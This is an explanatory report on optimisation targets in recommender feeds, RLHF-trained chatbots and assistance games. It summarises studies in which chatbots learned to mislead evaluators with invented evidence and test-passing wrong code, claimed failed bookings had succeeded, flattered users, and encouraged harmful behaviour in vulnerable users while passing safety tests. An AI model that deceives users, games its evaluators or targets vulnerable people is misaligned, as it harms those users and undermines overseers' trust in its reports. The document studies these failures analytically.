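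Settings give users a choice that the platform can't outweigh in this way, but users often struggle to get the recommendations they want even with these controls. Defaults also matter. In 2023 X let people choose between an algorithmic feed, which was the default, and a chronological one. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) found in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* that 76 per cent of their participants were on the algorithmic feed.

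The researchers randomly assigned 4,965 American users to a chronological or an algorithmic feed for about seven weeks. Among people who had started on the chronological feed, those who moved to the algorithmic one became more engaged, and their views on policy and current events moved 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction, compared with those who stayed. Moving people off the algorithmic feed had no comparable effect on their views. One reason is that the algorithm had led users to follow conservative activists, whom they kept following after it was turned off. A chronological feed may therefore still contain posts from accounts that the algorithm helped to choose. However, users had chosen their original feed settings themselves, so those who started on the chronological feed may differ in other ways from those who started on the algorithmic one.

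Surveys and settings do not let users decide what the company counts as success. In *Recommending With, Not For*, Ekstrand, Razi and colleagues (2025) argue that users should help decide this. They draw on participatory design, which began in Scandinavia as a way for trade unions to influence the technology used at work. Their scale of participation runs from *consultation*, in which designers ask for opinions but make the decisions themselves, to *co-production*, in which participants have an equal say over a project's goals and outcomes.

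For a recommender system, this would mean that users, creators and others affected join the designers in defining the problem and choosing the data, the ranking objective and the tests. In full co-production, they would also have equal authority to decide whether the tests show the system is fit to release. On Twitter, such a group could have asked why the ranking gave a reply as much weight as 27 likes, and lowered that weight. At Facebook, it could have approved Stepanov's repair even if it lowered MSI somewhat.

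One example from Ekstrand and colleagues is a tool to help schoolteachers find factual texts for their pupils. In interviews, teachers said that ordinary search engines often led them to material behind paywalls and did not find what they were looking for. Ekstrand and colleagues want teachers to help set the learning objective and the metrics as well as supply requirements like these, since teachers know what a text has to do in a lesson. They also describe a study by Smith and colleagues that took a step in this direction. People who provide content on social media and dating sites discussed designers' measures of fairness and tried to formalise their own.

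Ekstrand and colleagues present an argument and a research agenda but do not test their proposal. They acknowledge that even experienced designers can find the metrics hard to interpret, that participants will want conflicting things, and that a company's need for revenue may conflict with sharing power. They expect to start with small systems, because a group of manageable size can't easily represent users worldwide. These obstacles are serious for a platform like Facebook but much less so for a school search tool. They also criticise projects that hold a single workshop on designs already made and call it participation.

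### Field experiments with other rankings

No field experiment has yet given users control over a large platform's metrics. In several, researchers changed the ranking themselves, and the effects were smaller than criticism of engagement ranking might suggest.

*Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (2024) describes an experiment on X during the 2024 American election campaign. A browser extension moved posts that expressed partisan hostility or anti-democratic attitudes up or down in people's feeds. The experiment measured *affective polarisation*, which means liking one's own party and disliking the other. Reducing people's exposure to hostile posts warmed their feelings towards the other party by about 2 points on a 100-point scale. The Decoder's *Study shows how feed ranking shapes political hostility* reports that these participants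 also spent less time on X and gave fewer likes. A company that judged the change by engagement would therefore have counted it as a loss.

In *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) ran a larger and longer test, randomly assigning 9,386 people on Facebook, Reddit and X to the normal ranking or one of five alternatives for up to six months around the same election. One alternative promoted posts that showed qualities such as curiosity and compassion, a second did the same and demoted toxic posts, and a third added news from credible sources. The fourth replaced political posts with ones that challenged party stereotypes, and the fifth replaced them with ones that a language model predicted both Republicans and Democrats would value.

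Averaged over the five, the gap between people's feelings towards the two parties shrank by about 1.5 points on a 100-point scale. Stray and colleagues compare this with an average rise of 0.6 points a year over recent decades. Active use fell by 0.37 minutes a day on Facebook and 0.2 on Reddit, but rose by 0.32 on X. People reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms, and the researchers found no effect on well-being, knowledge of the news or support for partisan violence. The extension worked only on desktop computers, so a change by the platforms themselves might have a larger effect.

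The worse experiences count against the hope that a ranking can both serve society and please its users, but an experiment on the social network Bluesky was more encouraging. William Brady and colleagues built three feeds and assigned 2,000 Democrats and Republicans to them for eight weeks around the election. According to Northwestern University's *Researchers found that ‘diversifying’ social feeds cut exposure to toxic content* (2026), the engagement feed raised moral outrage and political content by about 37 per cent compared with a chronological feed before the election, and by nearly 80 per cent after it. A third feed limited the influence of people who post very often and made toxic posts less likely to appear. Its users saw less toxic content than users of the engagement feed and, after the election, enjoyed Bluesky more.

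Bluesky's users lean left, and the researchers built the engagement feed to imitate those on larger platforms. Still, the experiment adds to the evidence that engagement can be a poor guide even to what users enjoy. Participants in these studies reported their experiences and attitudes, but researchers designed the rankings and chose which outcomes mattered. In Stray's project, a panel of academic judges assessed the competing proposals. The results show that better targets may exist, but they don't show that users would have chosen those targets.

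### People who never see the feed

All this feedback comes from people who use the platform. Ekstrand and colleagues point out that a recommender also affects the people its content is about, such as a community in the news, and the creators who depend on it for an audience. When a Polish party makes most of its posts negative to rank higher, this can affect voters who have never opened Facebook. Some European parties told Facebook that they had shifted their policy positions to do better on the platform.

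Questions about single posts are a poor way to find such effects, because each user answers only for herself. In Milli and colleagues' simulated feed, attacks on the other side remained because readers did not object to them enough. The people under attack might have objected, but they never saw the feed and nobody asked them about it. Measuring affective polarisation helps somewhat, since it records how users feel about others, but it still relies on the users' own answers.

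Ekstrand and colleagues would include non-users in the design group and ask its first members who else is missing. A platform with billions of users would find it difficult to choose these people, who would also need access to data. A creator can't tell from a single recommendation list whether the system gives others a better chance, and a voter who notices that campaigns have become nastier can't see the ranking formula. Facebook's researchers could connect the nastier campaigns to the formula because they had the parties' accounts and the company's own figures.

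## Chatbots trained on people's approval

When a system optimises clicks or hospital bills, asking people to judge the results can reveal what the measure leaves out. But companies already train chatbots partly on people's ratings of their answers, so human feedback is itself the proxy. The intended goal is an answer that is true and serves the person who asked. A confident tone, an invented statistic or a compliment can raise the rating without improving the answer, so each can be a superficial success feature.

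### How ratings become a training target

A chatbot begins as a language model that has learned to predict text and then to imitate good answers. *Reinforcement learning from human feedback*, or RLHF, further trains it to give answers that people prefer.

The model writes two answers to the same question, and a rater picks the better one. Once the developers have many such choices, they train a second model to predict them. This *reward model* gives every answer a score, and the difference between two scores sets the predicted chance that a rater will prefer one answer to the other:

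chance that a rater prefers A to B = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(score of B − score of A))

If answer A scores 2 and answer B scores 1, the predicted chance that a rater prefers A is 73 per cent. Training adjusts the scores until the predictions fit the raters' choices as closely as possible. After that, the reward model can score new answers without a rater.

The chatbot then answers a large number of questions, the reward model scores the answers, and reinforcement learning makes high-scoring kinds of answer more frequent. The reward model has learned only from answers like those the original chatbot gave, so developers often add a penalty for drifting away from them:

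training target = reward model's score − λ × distance from the original model

The usual measure of distance is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which grows as the chatbot gives more answers that the original model would rarely have given. The penalty is this distance multiplied by λ. Suppose a change of style raises the average score by 0.5 and adds 3 to the distance. Training favours the change if λ is 0.1, because the added penalty is 0.3, but not if λ is 0.2, because the added penalty is then 0.6.

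What the chatbot optimises can differ from what people want because the reward model mispredicts the raters' judgements or because the raters misjudge the answers.

### Optimising a reward model too far

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton measured the gap between a reward model's scores and raters' judgements. Human ratings at every stage would have cost too much, so they used a large "gold" reward model in place of human raters. They used it to choose the better answer in each of 100,000 pairs, and trained smaller reward models on most of those choices. They then optimised a chatbot against one of the smaller models and checked the results with the gold model.

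The simplest way to optimise is *best-of-n* sampling, in which the chatbot writes n answers and keeps the one that the smaller model scores highest. The KL distance is then ln n − (n − 1)/n. If d is the square root of that distance, the gold score follows the curve

gold score = d × (α − β × d)

where α is the rate of improvement at the start and β determines how soon improvement turns into decline. The score peaks at d = α/(2β) and is back at its starting level at d = α/β. Both constants depend on the reward model. With the invented values α = 1 and β = 0.25, the curve gives these results:

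| Answers to choose from (n) | d | Gold score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.80 | 0.64 |
| 147 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 3.16 | 0.66 |

Picking the best of 60,000 answers is hardly better here than picking the best of four, although the smaller model's own score keeps rising. Gao, Schulman and Hilton chose the formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 answers, and it held when they tested it on 60,000.

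Reinforcement learning produces a similar rise and fall, with a slightly different formula:

gold score = d × (α − β × ln d)

Larger reward models and more comparisons reduced the damage, though reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance. The drift penalty made the gold score level off earlier, much as stopping training early would have done, but it didn't improve the score at any given distance. The researchers warn that this finding may depend on their training settings.

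Fresh ratings look more promising. If developers collect new comparisons and retrain the reward model in each of k rounds, the formula predicts a gain of β × d × ln k, provided that α and β stay the same from round to round and the distances add up. With α = 1, β = 0.4 and d = 8, the formula gives a gold score of 1.35 after one long round and 3.56 after two rounds of half the length. The gain cannot keep growing indefinitely as the rounds get shorter, and the researchers derived this prediction without testing it. Still, it is consistent with Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's argument for revising a target regularly.

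New ratings help the reward model predict raters' judgements more accurately, but they do not correct the raters' own mistakes. The experiment leaves this problem out because it treats the gold model as right by definition. Gao, Schulman and Hilton acknowledge this and cite a robotic hand that was trained on human feedback and learned to look as if it was grasping a ball without doing so. Raters who saw the hand from the same angle would have approved of it again in the next round.

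### Wrong answers that convince people

To measure this remaining gap, researchers need tasks with known correct answers and people who try to judge the models' answers. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) compared language models before and after RLHF on two such tasks.

In the reading task, the model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. Evaluators with experience of teaching, writing or similar work had three minutes to decide which answer was correct, with the passage in front of them. In the programming task, students who knew Python had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and could run tests. The evaluators earned more money for correct verdicts and did not know whether an answer came from the model before or after training.

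Wen and colleagues tried two reward models for the reading task. One was trained on general ratings from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare two models' answers, and the other on ratings of arguments about this kind of question. In the programming task, they rewarded the model for passing the two simplest tests available, because evaluators in a pilot study had written an average of 2.4 simple tests per program.

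| Training signal | Change in approval (percentage points) | Share of verdicts that were wrong | Share of wrong answers that evaluators accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, general ratings | +9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Reading, ratings for this task | +6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Programming, two simple tests | +14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Approval rose in all three cases, while correctness barely changed. With the task-specific reward model, evaluators ended up wrong more than half the time. They had not become careless, since they used their full three minutes on the reading task both before and after the model was trained, and spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs.

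Before training, the reading model's wrong answers were often easy to spot because it cited irrelevant evidence or switched from defending one answer to defending the other. After training, its arguments for wrong answers were more consistent, and their logical errors were harder to see. It picked out fragments of the passage that seemed to support its answer and made up other evidence. On a question about open-access journals, it supported the wrong answer with invented quotations full of economic statistics. One evaluator accepted the answer and gave the statistics as a reason.

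Wrong programs from the untrained model typically failed the first test that an evaluator wrote, while those from the trained model could pass all of the evaluator's tests, even when they passed fewer of the benchmark's own tests. The trained model's wrong programs were also harder to read, with fewer separate functions and more tangled logic, so evaluators relied more on testing, which the model had learned to pass. The trained model also made fewer of the obvious mistakes that evaluators looked for first.

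For comparison, Wen and colleagues trained models directly on whether their answers were correct. These models became more accurate, and their remaining errors misled people far less often, so the problem came from the training signal rather than from reinforcement learning itself. The experiments used models with only 7 billion parameters, small by current standards, and gave evaluators short time limits. But a company that spot-checks its chatbot's answers could make the same mistake as the evaluators, because its checkers may also find wrong answers convincing.

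### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, which had 500 million weekly users. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. This is *sycophancy*, which means telling people what they want to hear at the expense of accuracy or their interests.

*Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the second of OpenAI's two published accounts, explains how the update came about. OpenAI trains its models on a weighted combination of reward signals for qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users like the answers. The update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT. OpenAI considers this signal useful because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. But users sometimes favour agreeable answers,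 and OpenAI believes the update's changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

Giving users' approval more weight can make a chatbot favour flattery over candour, as an invented example shows. Suppose someone asks for an opinion on a poor business plan. A candid answer scores 0.8 on the existing signals and 0.4 on approval, while a flattering one scores 0.6 and 0.9. The total is the first score plus the approval score multiplied by its weight. With a weight of 0.2, the candid answer wins by 0.88 to 0.78. If the weight rises to 0.6 and the scores stay the same, the flattering answer wins by 1.14 to 1.04.

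Before the launch, OpenAI's automated evaluations of the model's behaviour had generally looked good. Users also seemed to like the model in an A/B test, which gives a small group the new version and compares their reactions with those of other users. OpenAI's staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy, but none of the evaluations used to decide on a launch measured it. Some expert testers thought the model "felt" slightly off. OpenAI put the users' approval ahead of the testers' impressions, and later called that the wrong decision.

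By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI could see from early use and user feedback that something was wrong. That night it changed the model's standing instructions, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. OpenAI limited the damage from a faulty target because it noticed within days and could reverse the change, which is the kind of speed that Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model requires.

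OpenAI promised to test for sycophancy before future launches and to let concerns about a model's behaviour block a launch even when the metrics are good. It also planned to give more weight to hands-on testing and to invite volunteers to try some models early. In its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI attributed the sycophancy to focusing too much on short-term feedback. It said it would weight long-term satisfaction heavily and explore "broader, democratic feedback" on ChatGPT's default behaviour.

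OpenAI wrote both accounts, and neither gives a figure for how sycophantic the model became or how much the thumbs signal contributed. The update also changed how the model used memory and newer data, and OpenAI describes its explanation as an early assessment. The accounts are stronger evidence about the decision to launch than about the cause of the sycophancy. Users had a say through their ratings and the A/B test, but these showed whether users liked the new version, which was a poor measure of whether it served them well.

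### Training directly on users' ratings

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, had already tested what happens when a chatbot is trained only on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. They started with a small chatbot, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which had been through safety training and behaved well in almost every test. Other language models played the users and rated its replies. In each round, the researchers trained the chatbot to make well-rated replies more likely and badly rated ones less likely.

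In one setting, users asked the chatbot to book a trip, but the booking tool failed. Users could not see the error and tended to give a thumbs-down when the chatbot mentioned it. The chatbot learned to claim that the booking had succeeded, or to talk the user out of travelling. In a therapy setting, users wanted approval for harmful behaviour such as drug use or violence, and the chatbot learned to encourage them. These changes appeared within a few rounds of training.

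Not everyone in therapy would reward such encouragement, so the researchers repeated the experiment with only 2 per cent of users doing so. These users' background information implied that they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot. The chatbot learned to recognise them, encouraged their harmful wishes and behaved properly with everyone else. It could identify them because users reveal a lot about themselves in conversation, whereas a chatbot normally has no information about a paid rater.

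An average rating would not reveal this harm, because most users receive good answers and the vulnerable minority approve of the bad ones. Giving the minority's ratings more weight would make the harm worse. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxic language also failed to detect it. When 2 per cent of users were vulnerable, the chatbot scored the same on these tests after training as before.

Two fixes had mixed results. Adding ordinary safety examples to the training data did little to reduce the harmful therapy replies, even when they made up three-quarters of the data, but it made the chatbot look safer on standard tests. Using another language model to remove harmful conversations from the training data worked better in some settings. In the booking task, the chatbot stopped lying about bookings but began to discourage users from making them, for instance by asking whether they really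 wanted to visit New York in such weather.

The study's main weakness is that no real people took part. Williams and colleagues admit that their simulated feedback is not typical of real users, but argue that it only has to resemble feedback from a small minority of them. The study therefore shows what this training can do, but does not estimate how often it does so.

### Do real users prefer flattery?

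*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compared 11 language models with human advisers. The models approved of users' past or planned actions 49 per cent more often than people did. When members of a Reddit forum had judged the writer of a post to be in the wrong, the models sided with the writer 51 per cent of the time. The Decoder describes one example, in which someone had hung rubbish on a tree in a park without bins. The most popular human reply explained that visitors were supposed to take their rubbish home. GPT-4o's reply praised the writer's intention to clean up and called the lack of bins unfortunate.

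Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 people. In the most realistic one, 800 participants discussed a quarrel from their own lives with either a sycophantic chatbot or a non-sycophantic one. Afterwards, those who had talked to the sycophantic chatbot were about 25 per cent more convinced that they were right, and about 10 per cent less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. They also trusted the chatbot more and were more inclined to use it again. An earlier version of the paper, *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), reports that they rated its answers 9 per cent higher for quality.

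The experiments measured intentions after one conversation, so they do not show how many friendships suffered. Users' ratings leave out the other person in the quarrel, who is affected by the chatbot's advice but never rates it. In an exploratory analysis in the 2025 version, the sycophantic chatbot was less likely to mention that person or consider their point of view.

People showed a similar preference when they chose between chatbots directly. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), 500 people had short conversations with a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging chatbot, then chose which one to continue with. They chose the sycophantic one 54.6 per cent of the time, compared with the third expected by chance. Those who chose it tended to say it understood them best, but they were no more likely than others to say it gave the most useful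 advice.

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, looked for more serious effects in 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude. Two of the researchers work at Anthropic. They searched for conversations that could lead people to form false beliefs or to hand over moral judgements and personal decisions that should reflect their own values. They call this risk *disempowerment potential*. Even the most common severe form, a risk of distorted beliefs, appeared in fewer than one conversation in a thousand.

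In a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe disempowerment potential received a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average. The comparison is limited because users chose which conversations to rate, and nobody knows how they would have rated a different reply. Still, it suggests that users seldom find such conversations unpleasant at the time.

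Companies do not have to train on these raw ratings. Sharma and colleagues took a reward model that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers, and used it to pick the best of up to 32 replies to invented prompts that invited disempowering answers. Choosing from more replies barely changed the share of picks that were disempowering. The reward model therefore lacked the strong bias towards such replies that users' ratings would suggest, but it did little to reduce them.

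These studies found no clear improvement in chatbots by the end of 2025. OpenAI considered the GPT-4o it restored more balanced than the version it withdrew. But GPT-4o was among the 11 models that Cheng and colleagues tested, and even the least sycophantic of them approved of users' actions far more often than people did, according to The Decoder. Among the Claude conversations that users rated, the share with disempowerment potential rose between late 2024 and late 2025, though it stayed below 10 per cent. Sharma and colleagues cannot tell how much of the rise came from newer models and how much from changes in who gave feedback or what they were willing to discuss. Neither study covers models released in 2026.

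### Quick ratings and considered judgements

Pressing thumbs-up reports a reaction to one answer, while deciding how a chatbot should respond when a user is in the wrong is a judgement about its goal. A person can want honest advice in general and still enjoy hearing that a quarrel was the other side's fault. The survey answers that changed the ranking of tweets were more deliberate than clicks, but they were also about individual tweets.

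A rating also combines several possible reasons into one number. Parris (2026), in *Semantic Reward Collapse and the Preservation of Epistemic Integrity*, suggests recording separately whether people disliked an answer because it was false or because it interrupted them, but has not tested the idea. Separate records could help only with faults that raters notice. Giving raters more time and better information, and collecting their feedback later, can help them notice more.

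In the reading task, evaluators still accepted 65 per cent of the trained chatbot's wrong answers, even though the task-specific reward model had learned from people told to do their best without a time limit. This is not a complete test, because the evaluators had only three minutes and might have caught more errors with longer. The task's correct answers came from groups of three to five people who had worked without a time limit. Several people taking their time could therefore reach a reliable judgement, but a reward model trained on individual ratings did not preserve that reliability when the chatbot was optimised against it.

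Better information helps when it reveals what the chatbot could otherwise hide. A user who saw the failed booking would have no reason to reward a claim that it had succeeded, and training on whether programs were actually correct made them better and less misleading. Other information makes little difference. In one experiment by Cheng and colleagues, flattery influenced participants about equally whether they believed the advice came from an AI or a person. A warning label would therefore probably not help much, and personal advice has no hidden test result that a company could show the user instead.

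People who rate advice later can take into account what happened after they followed it. Some of the Claude conversations contained signs that users had already sent messages Claude drafted for them, often to partners or relatives, and regretted it, with remarks such as "it wasn't me". Conversations with signs that users had acted against their own values received far fewer thumbs-up than average, while those in which users might do so received more than average. For this kind of harm, approval appears to turn into disapproval over time, although the comparison is between different conversations rather than earlier and later ratings by the same people.

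A later rating can still reward bad advice. In another simulation by Williams and colleagues, users asked whether they should try something harmful, such as smoking, and gave part of their feedback after they had decided. Those who went ahead had a pleasant experience at first and rated the chatbot well, so it learned to leave out the risks. The delay was only one turn of conversation, while the harm from smoking takes decades. A company that waited that long for ratings would have replaced the chatbot many times by then.

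Delaying the rating also doesn't help people who never discover the mistake. Conversations in which users of Claude had adopted false beliefs, including elaborate conspiracy theories, received more thumbs-up than average. Some of these users had ended relationships or confronted supposed conspirators, and most still held their false beliefs. If asked about their long-term satisfaction a year later, they might well give another good rating. The people they confronted or left would be more likely to report that something had gone wrong, but they can't rate the conversations.

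## An assistant that learns the goal while it helps

The feeds and chatbots in the earlier cases optimised targets that their makers had fixed in advance. An *assistance game* is a mathematical model of a machine that has no fixed target and has to learn what a person wants while helping them.

### One reward that only the person knows

*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) builds on an older technique, inverse reinforcement learning, in which a program watches an expert and infers the goal that would explain the expert's behaviour. The paper identifies two flaws in this technique. First, a robot that watches someone make coffee should learn that the person wants coffee, but the technique can lead the robot to want coffee itself. Second, someone who makes coffee as efficiently as possible is a poor teacher, because she never shows the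 robot where the spare supplies are.

In their version, a person and a machine act in the same environment and receive the same reward. The reward depends on a quantity θ, which describes the person's goal, and only the person knows θ. The machine starts with a probability for each possible goal. Whenever the person does or says something, it updates those probabilities by Bayes' rule:

new probability of a goal ∝ old probability × chance that a person with that goal would do this

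(The symbol ∝ means "in proportion to".) Because the person and the machine share the same reward, both gain when the person teaches and the machine learns, and nobody has to program teaching or learning as a separate aim.

In one example, a person and a robot make paperclips, each worth θ, and staples, each worth 1 − θ. The person makes two items, and then the robot makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. Suppose θ is 0.49. If the person considers only the value of her own items, she makes two staples, worth 1.02 in total. The robot infers that she prefers staples and makes 90, worth 45.9. If she instead makes one of each, her items are worth only 1, but a robot that understands the signal makes 50 of each, worth 50. She loses 0.02 on her own items and gains 4.1 on the robot's. Under the best joint strategy, she makes one of each whenever θ is between about 0.45 and 0.55.

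A robot programmed to maximise staples would make 90 of them whatever she did. It would learn nothing from her choice because its goal would already be fixed. In an assistance game, the machine also has no score to inflate. *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) points out that the rewards come from the person's true goal rather than a reward model, and that the machine never sees them. It may therefore still be unsure at the end how well it did.

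The same reasoning can apply to a target that designers write down. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) summarises a follow-up called inverse reward design, in which the machine treats the written target as evidence of what its designers wanted in the situations they had in mind. A boat-racing agent using this method could treat the points in CoastRunners as a good guide in ordinary racing but a doubtful one in an isolated lagoon. In experiments, the method reduced reward hacking.

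### When to ask and when to act

Suppose an assistant is 70 per cent sure which of two goals a user has. Acting on the right goal is worth 10, acting on the wrong one is worth −20, and asking a question costs 1. If p is the probability that the assistant's best guess is right, then

value of acting = 10p − 20(1 − p) = 30p − 20

When the assistant is 70 per cent certain, acting is worth 1. A truthful answer would let it act correctly for certain, so asking is worth 10 − 1 = 9, and the assistant asks. At 98 per cent, acting is worth 9.4, so it acts. Acting and asking are worth the same at about 96.7 per cent. If the wrong action did less damage, the assistant would need less certainty before acting.

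Answers can mislead, because users misread questions or do not know what they want. If the answer points to the wrong goal 20 per cent of the time, asking and then following the answer is worth 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 20 − 1 = 3. That is still better than acting at once, but the assistant can do better by combining the answer with what it already knew. If the answer contradicts its first guess, the other goal is only 63 per cent likely, and acting on that goal is worth −1.1. Asking again is then worth 3, provided the errors in the two answers are independent. Asking a second time only when the first answer contradicts the guess is worth about 4.5 overall. A second question does not help if the user misunderstands it in the same way as the first.

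The choice also depends on what happens after a mistake. Suppose the user can undo a wrong action and the assistant then does the right thing, but the correction reduces the value of the result from 10 to 8. Acting at 70 per cent certainty is then worth 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 8 = 9.4, so the assistant should act and let the user correct it if it is wrong.

### Building houses in Minecraft

For years, researchers solved assistance games only when there were fewer than 20 possible goals. In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) used the video game Minecraft, in which players build things out of blocks. A person sees a blueprint of a house, and an assistant that cannot see it tries to help. With ten block types (counting air) and a grid of 11 × 10 × 10 positions, there are more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals. Both players gain 1 point for each correct change to the building and lose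 1 for each incorrect change.

The researchers first tried PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, but the assistants they trained with it learned to build almost nothing. Early in training, an assistant that does not know the goal mostly places blocks in the wrong position, so it learns from its rewards to leave the blocks alone. Rewarding the assistant only for its own actions helped slightly, but Laidlaw and colleagues warn that this could be dangerous, since an assistant might then earn more reward by preventing the person from acting so that it can do the work itself.

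The algorithm AssistanceZero separates working out the goal from deciding what to do. It extends AlphaZero, a program that learned to play chess and Go at a superhuman level. From everything the person and the assistant have done so far, a neural network predicts which type of block belongs in each position and what the person will do next. It also suggests promising actions and estimates how well the game will go. A search procedure then uses these predictions to test possible sequences of actions. When the person starts a roof, for example, the network can predict the rest, and the assistant can finish it while the person works elsewhere.

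For comparison, the researchers trained two assistants with methods used for language models. One learned to predict what people would build and acted only when it was confident. The other received further training to imitate an expert human helper. All three assistants worked with a simulated person.

| Assistant | Share of the house it built | Building actions by the simulated person |
|---|---|---|
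| None | – | 245 |
| Prediction only | 2.3% | 240 |
| Prediction, then imitation of an expert | 2.9% | 241 |
| AssistanceZero | 26.0% | 179 |

AssistanceZero cut the simulated person's work by 27 per cent. The comparison does not include RLHF. Laidlaw and colleagues thought RLHF would be hard to apply, because a rater would struggle to judge whether a single step to the left was useful.

Sixteen people then built houses alone, with AssistanceZero, with the imitation-trained assistant and with an expert human. The order varied, and they did not know which assistant they had. They needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than alone. They rated its helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5 on average, compared with 1.7 for the imitation-trained assistant and 4.0 for the human expert. Participants were impressed by how AssistanceZero learned from corrections. In one case, it had built the walls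 a block too high, and when the person removed one extra block, it helped remove the rest.

The study is small, but it tested the assistant with real people on houses that it had not seen in training. Its task suited the theory unusually well, because each participant had a complete and unchanging goal on the screen and the researchers could count the blocks that matched it. Someone who asks for help with a business plan has no finished version to compare the result with.

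### Tests with language models

*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) applies the ask-or-act calculation to language models. Its method, REVOIR, has a model list several things a user might mean and weigh how well each fits the conversation. The model then simulates answers to possible questions and estimates how much better it could act after hearing them. It asks only if the expected improvement is worth more than the user's time.

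In a simulated household, an assistant had to cook meals for users with unstated preferences, such as non-dairy milk. With example users to learn from, REVOIR satisfied between 56 and 59 per cent of the preferences. A model specially trained to ask questions satisfied 44 per cent and asked about five times as many questions. REVOIR also scored about 6 percentage points higher than an assistant that always asked. In a question-answering test, REVOIR asked less often when users could correct it afterwards, which is the right response when corrections take little effort.

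Ordinary reasoning models did not adapt in this way. They asked fewer questions when Nguyen-Hien and colleagues let them reason for longer, apparently because they used the extra reasoning to improve an answer to a question they might have misunderstood.

An assistant may also need to look for evidence that the user does not have. *Instructions Are Evidence, Not Objectives* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a user whose online checkout keeps timing out and who asks a coding agent to make it retry the payment. The project's records show that most of the timed-out payments had gone through, so an agent that follows the instruction literally will charge customers twice. The user would object to that but doesn't know it will happen, so asking what the user wants might not reveal the problem.

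Liu and colleagues built 64 tasks of this type, each with five requirements that an agent could discover from the project. Eight leading models had completion rates 53 to 67 percentage points lower with the user's partial instruction than with a full specification. Telling the models to treat the instruction as evidence, rather than follow it literally, raised the share of requirements they met by 16 to 34 points, but they still did worse than with a full specification. They often failed to open the decisive record, or repaired the reported fault without finding the rule behind it. So telling a model that the goal is uncertain helps, but the model also has to be good at investigating.

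Language models played the users in both studies, and *SWE-WhatIf* (2026) reports that simulated users can still differ from real ones in how they behave and where they fail. REVOIR also scores its possible actions using a language model's estimate of success, which is a proxy. The results are encouraging, but the evidence that the method helps real people still comes mainly from the Minecraft study.

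### Errors in models of human behaviour

To learn from what someone does, an assistant needs a model of how people with different goals behave. Even if it is rightly uncertain about the goal, it can do badly by trusting the person's answers too much. In the ask-or-act example, an assistant that assumes answers are always truthful expects asking to be worth 9. If answers mislead it 30 per cent of the time and it follows them, asking is worth 0, less than the 1 it would have got by acting on its first guess.

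Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, argue that the link between what people prefer and what they do is much more complex than any model in use. Those models usually assume that people choose the best action, perhaps with some random error. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, prove that the worst kind of small bias in behaviour can make the inferred goal wrong by an arbitrarily large amount. But they also find reasonable assumptions under which the error in the goal grows at most in proportion to the error in the model of the person, so that better models lead to better inferences even if no model is perfect.

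People who are still learning what they like are particularly hard to help. *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (2019) simulates a person who repeatedly chooses among options with unknown payoffs. An assistant that treated early experiments as settled preferences could leave the person worse off than having no assistant, but one with the correct model of how the person learned was able to help.

The Minecraft researchers compared models of people directly. Simulated builders trained only to maximise reward finished almost the whole house in ten minutes, while real people finished 80 per cent. Builders trained only to imitate people made mistakes that accumulated, and the best of them finished 41 per cent. Builders that combined imitation with planning came closest to real people, at 75 per cent. Assistants trained with these combined models generally performed best, and those trained with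 the reward-maximising builders performed worst. The imitation models used recordings of only 18 building sessions by five people, so a useful model of human behaviour does not always require much data, though building from a visible blueprint is a simple task to model.

An assistant can also learn a person's biases and goals together during the interaction, as *Zero-Shot Assistance in Sequential Decision Problems* (2022) proposes. This avoids fixing one model of human error in advance. But the same behaviour can fit several explanations. Someone who scrolls through a feed until two in the morning may enjoy it or may be unable to stop, and an assistant that only watches cannot tell which.

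Some researchers avoid inferring goals. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (2024) warns that an assistant can become directly harmful if the reward it infers is slightly wrong, and instead trains assistants to increase a person's *empowerment*, roughly the person's ability to affect what happens. *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (2025) applies the idea to coding assistants, but describes empowerment as a proxy for the person's reward. This approach therefore returns to a fixed target, though perhaps a safer one than clicks or approval.

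### Confidence in the wrong goal

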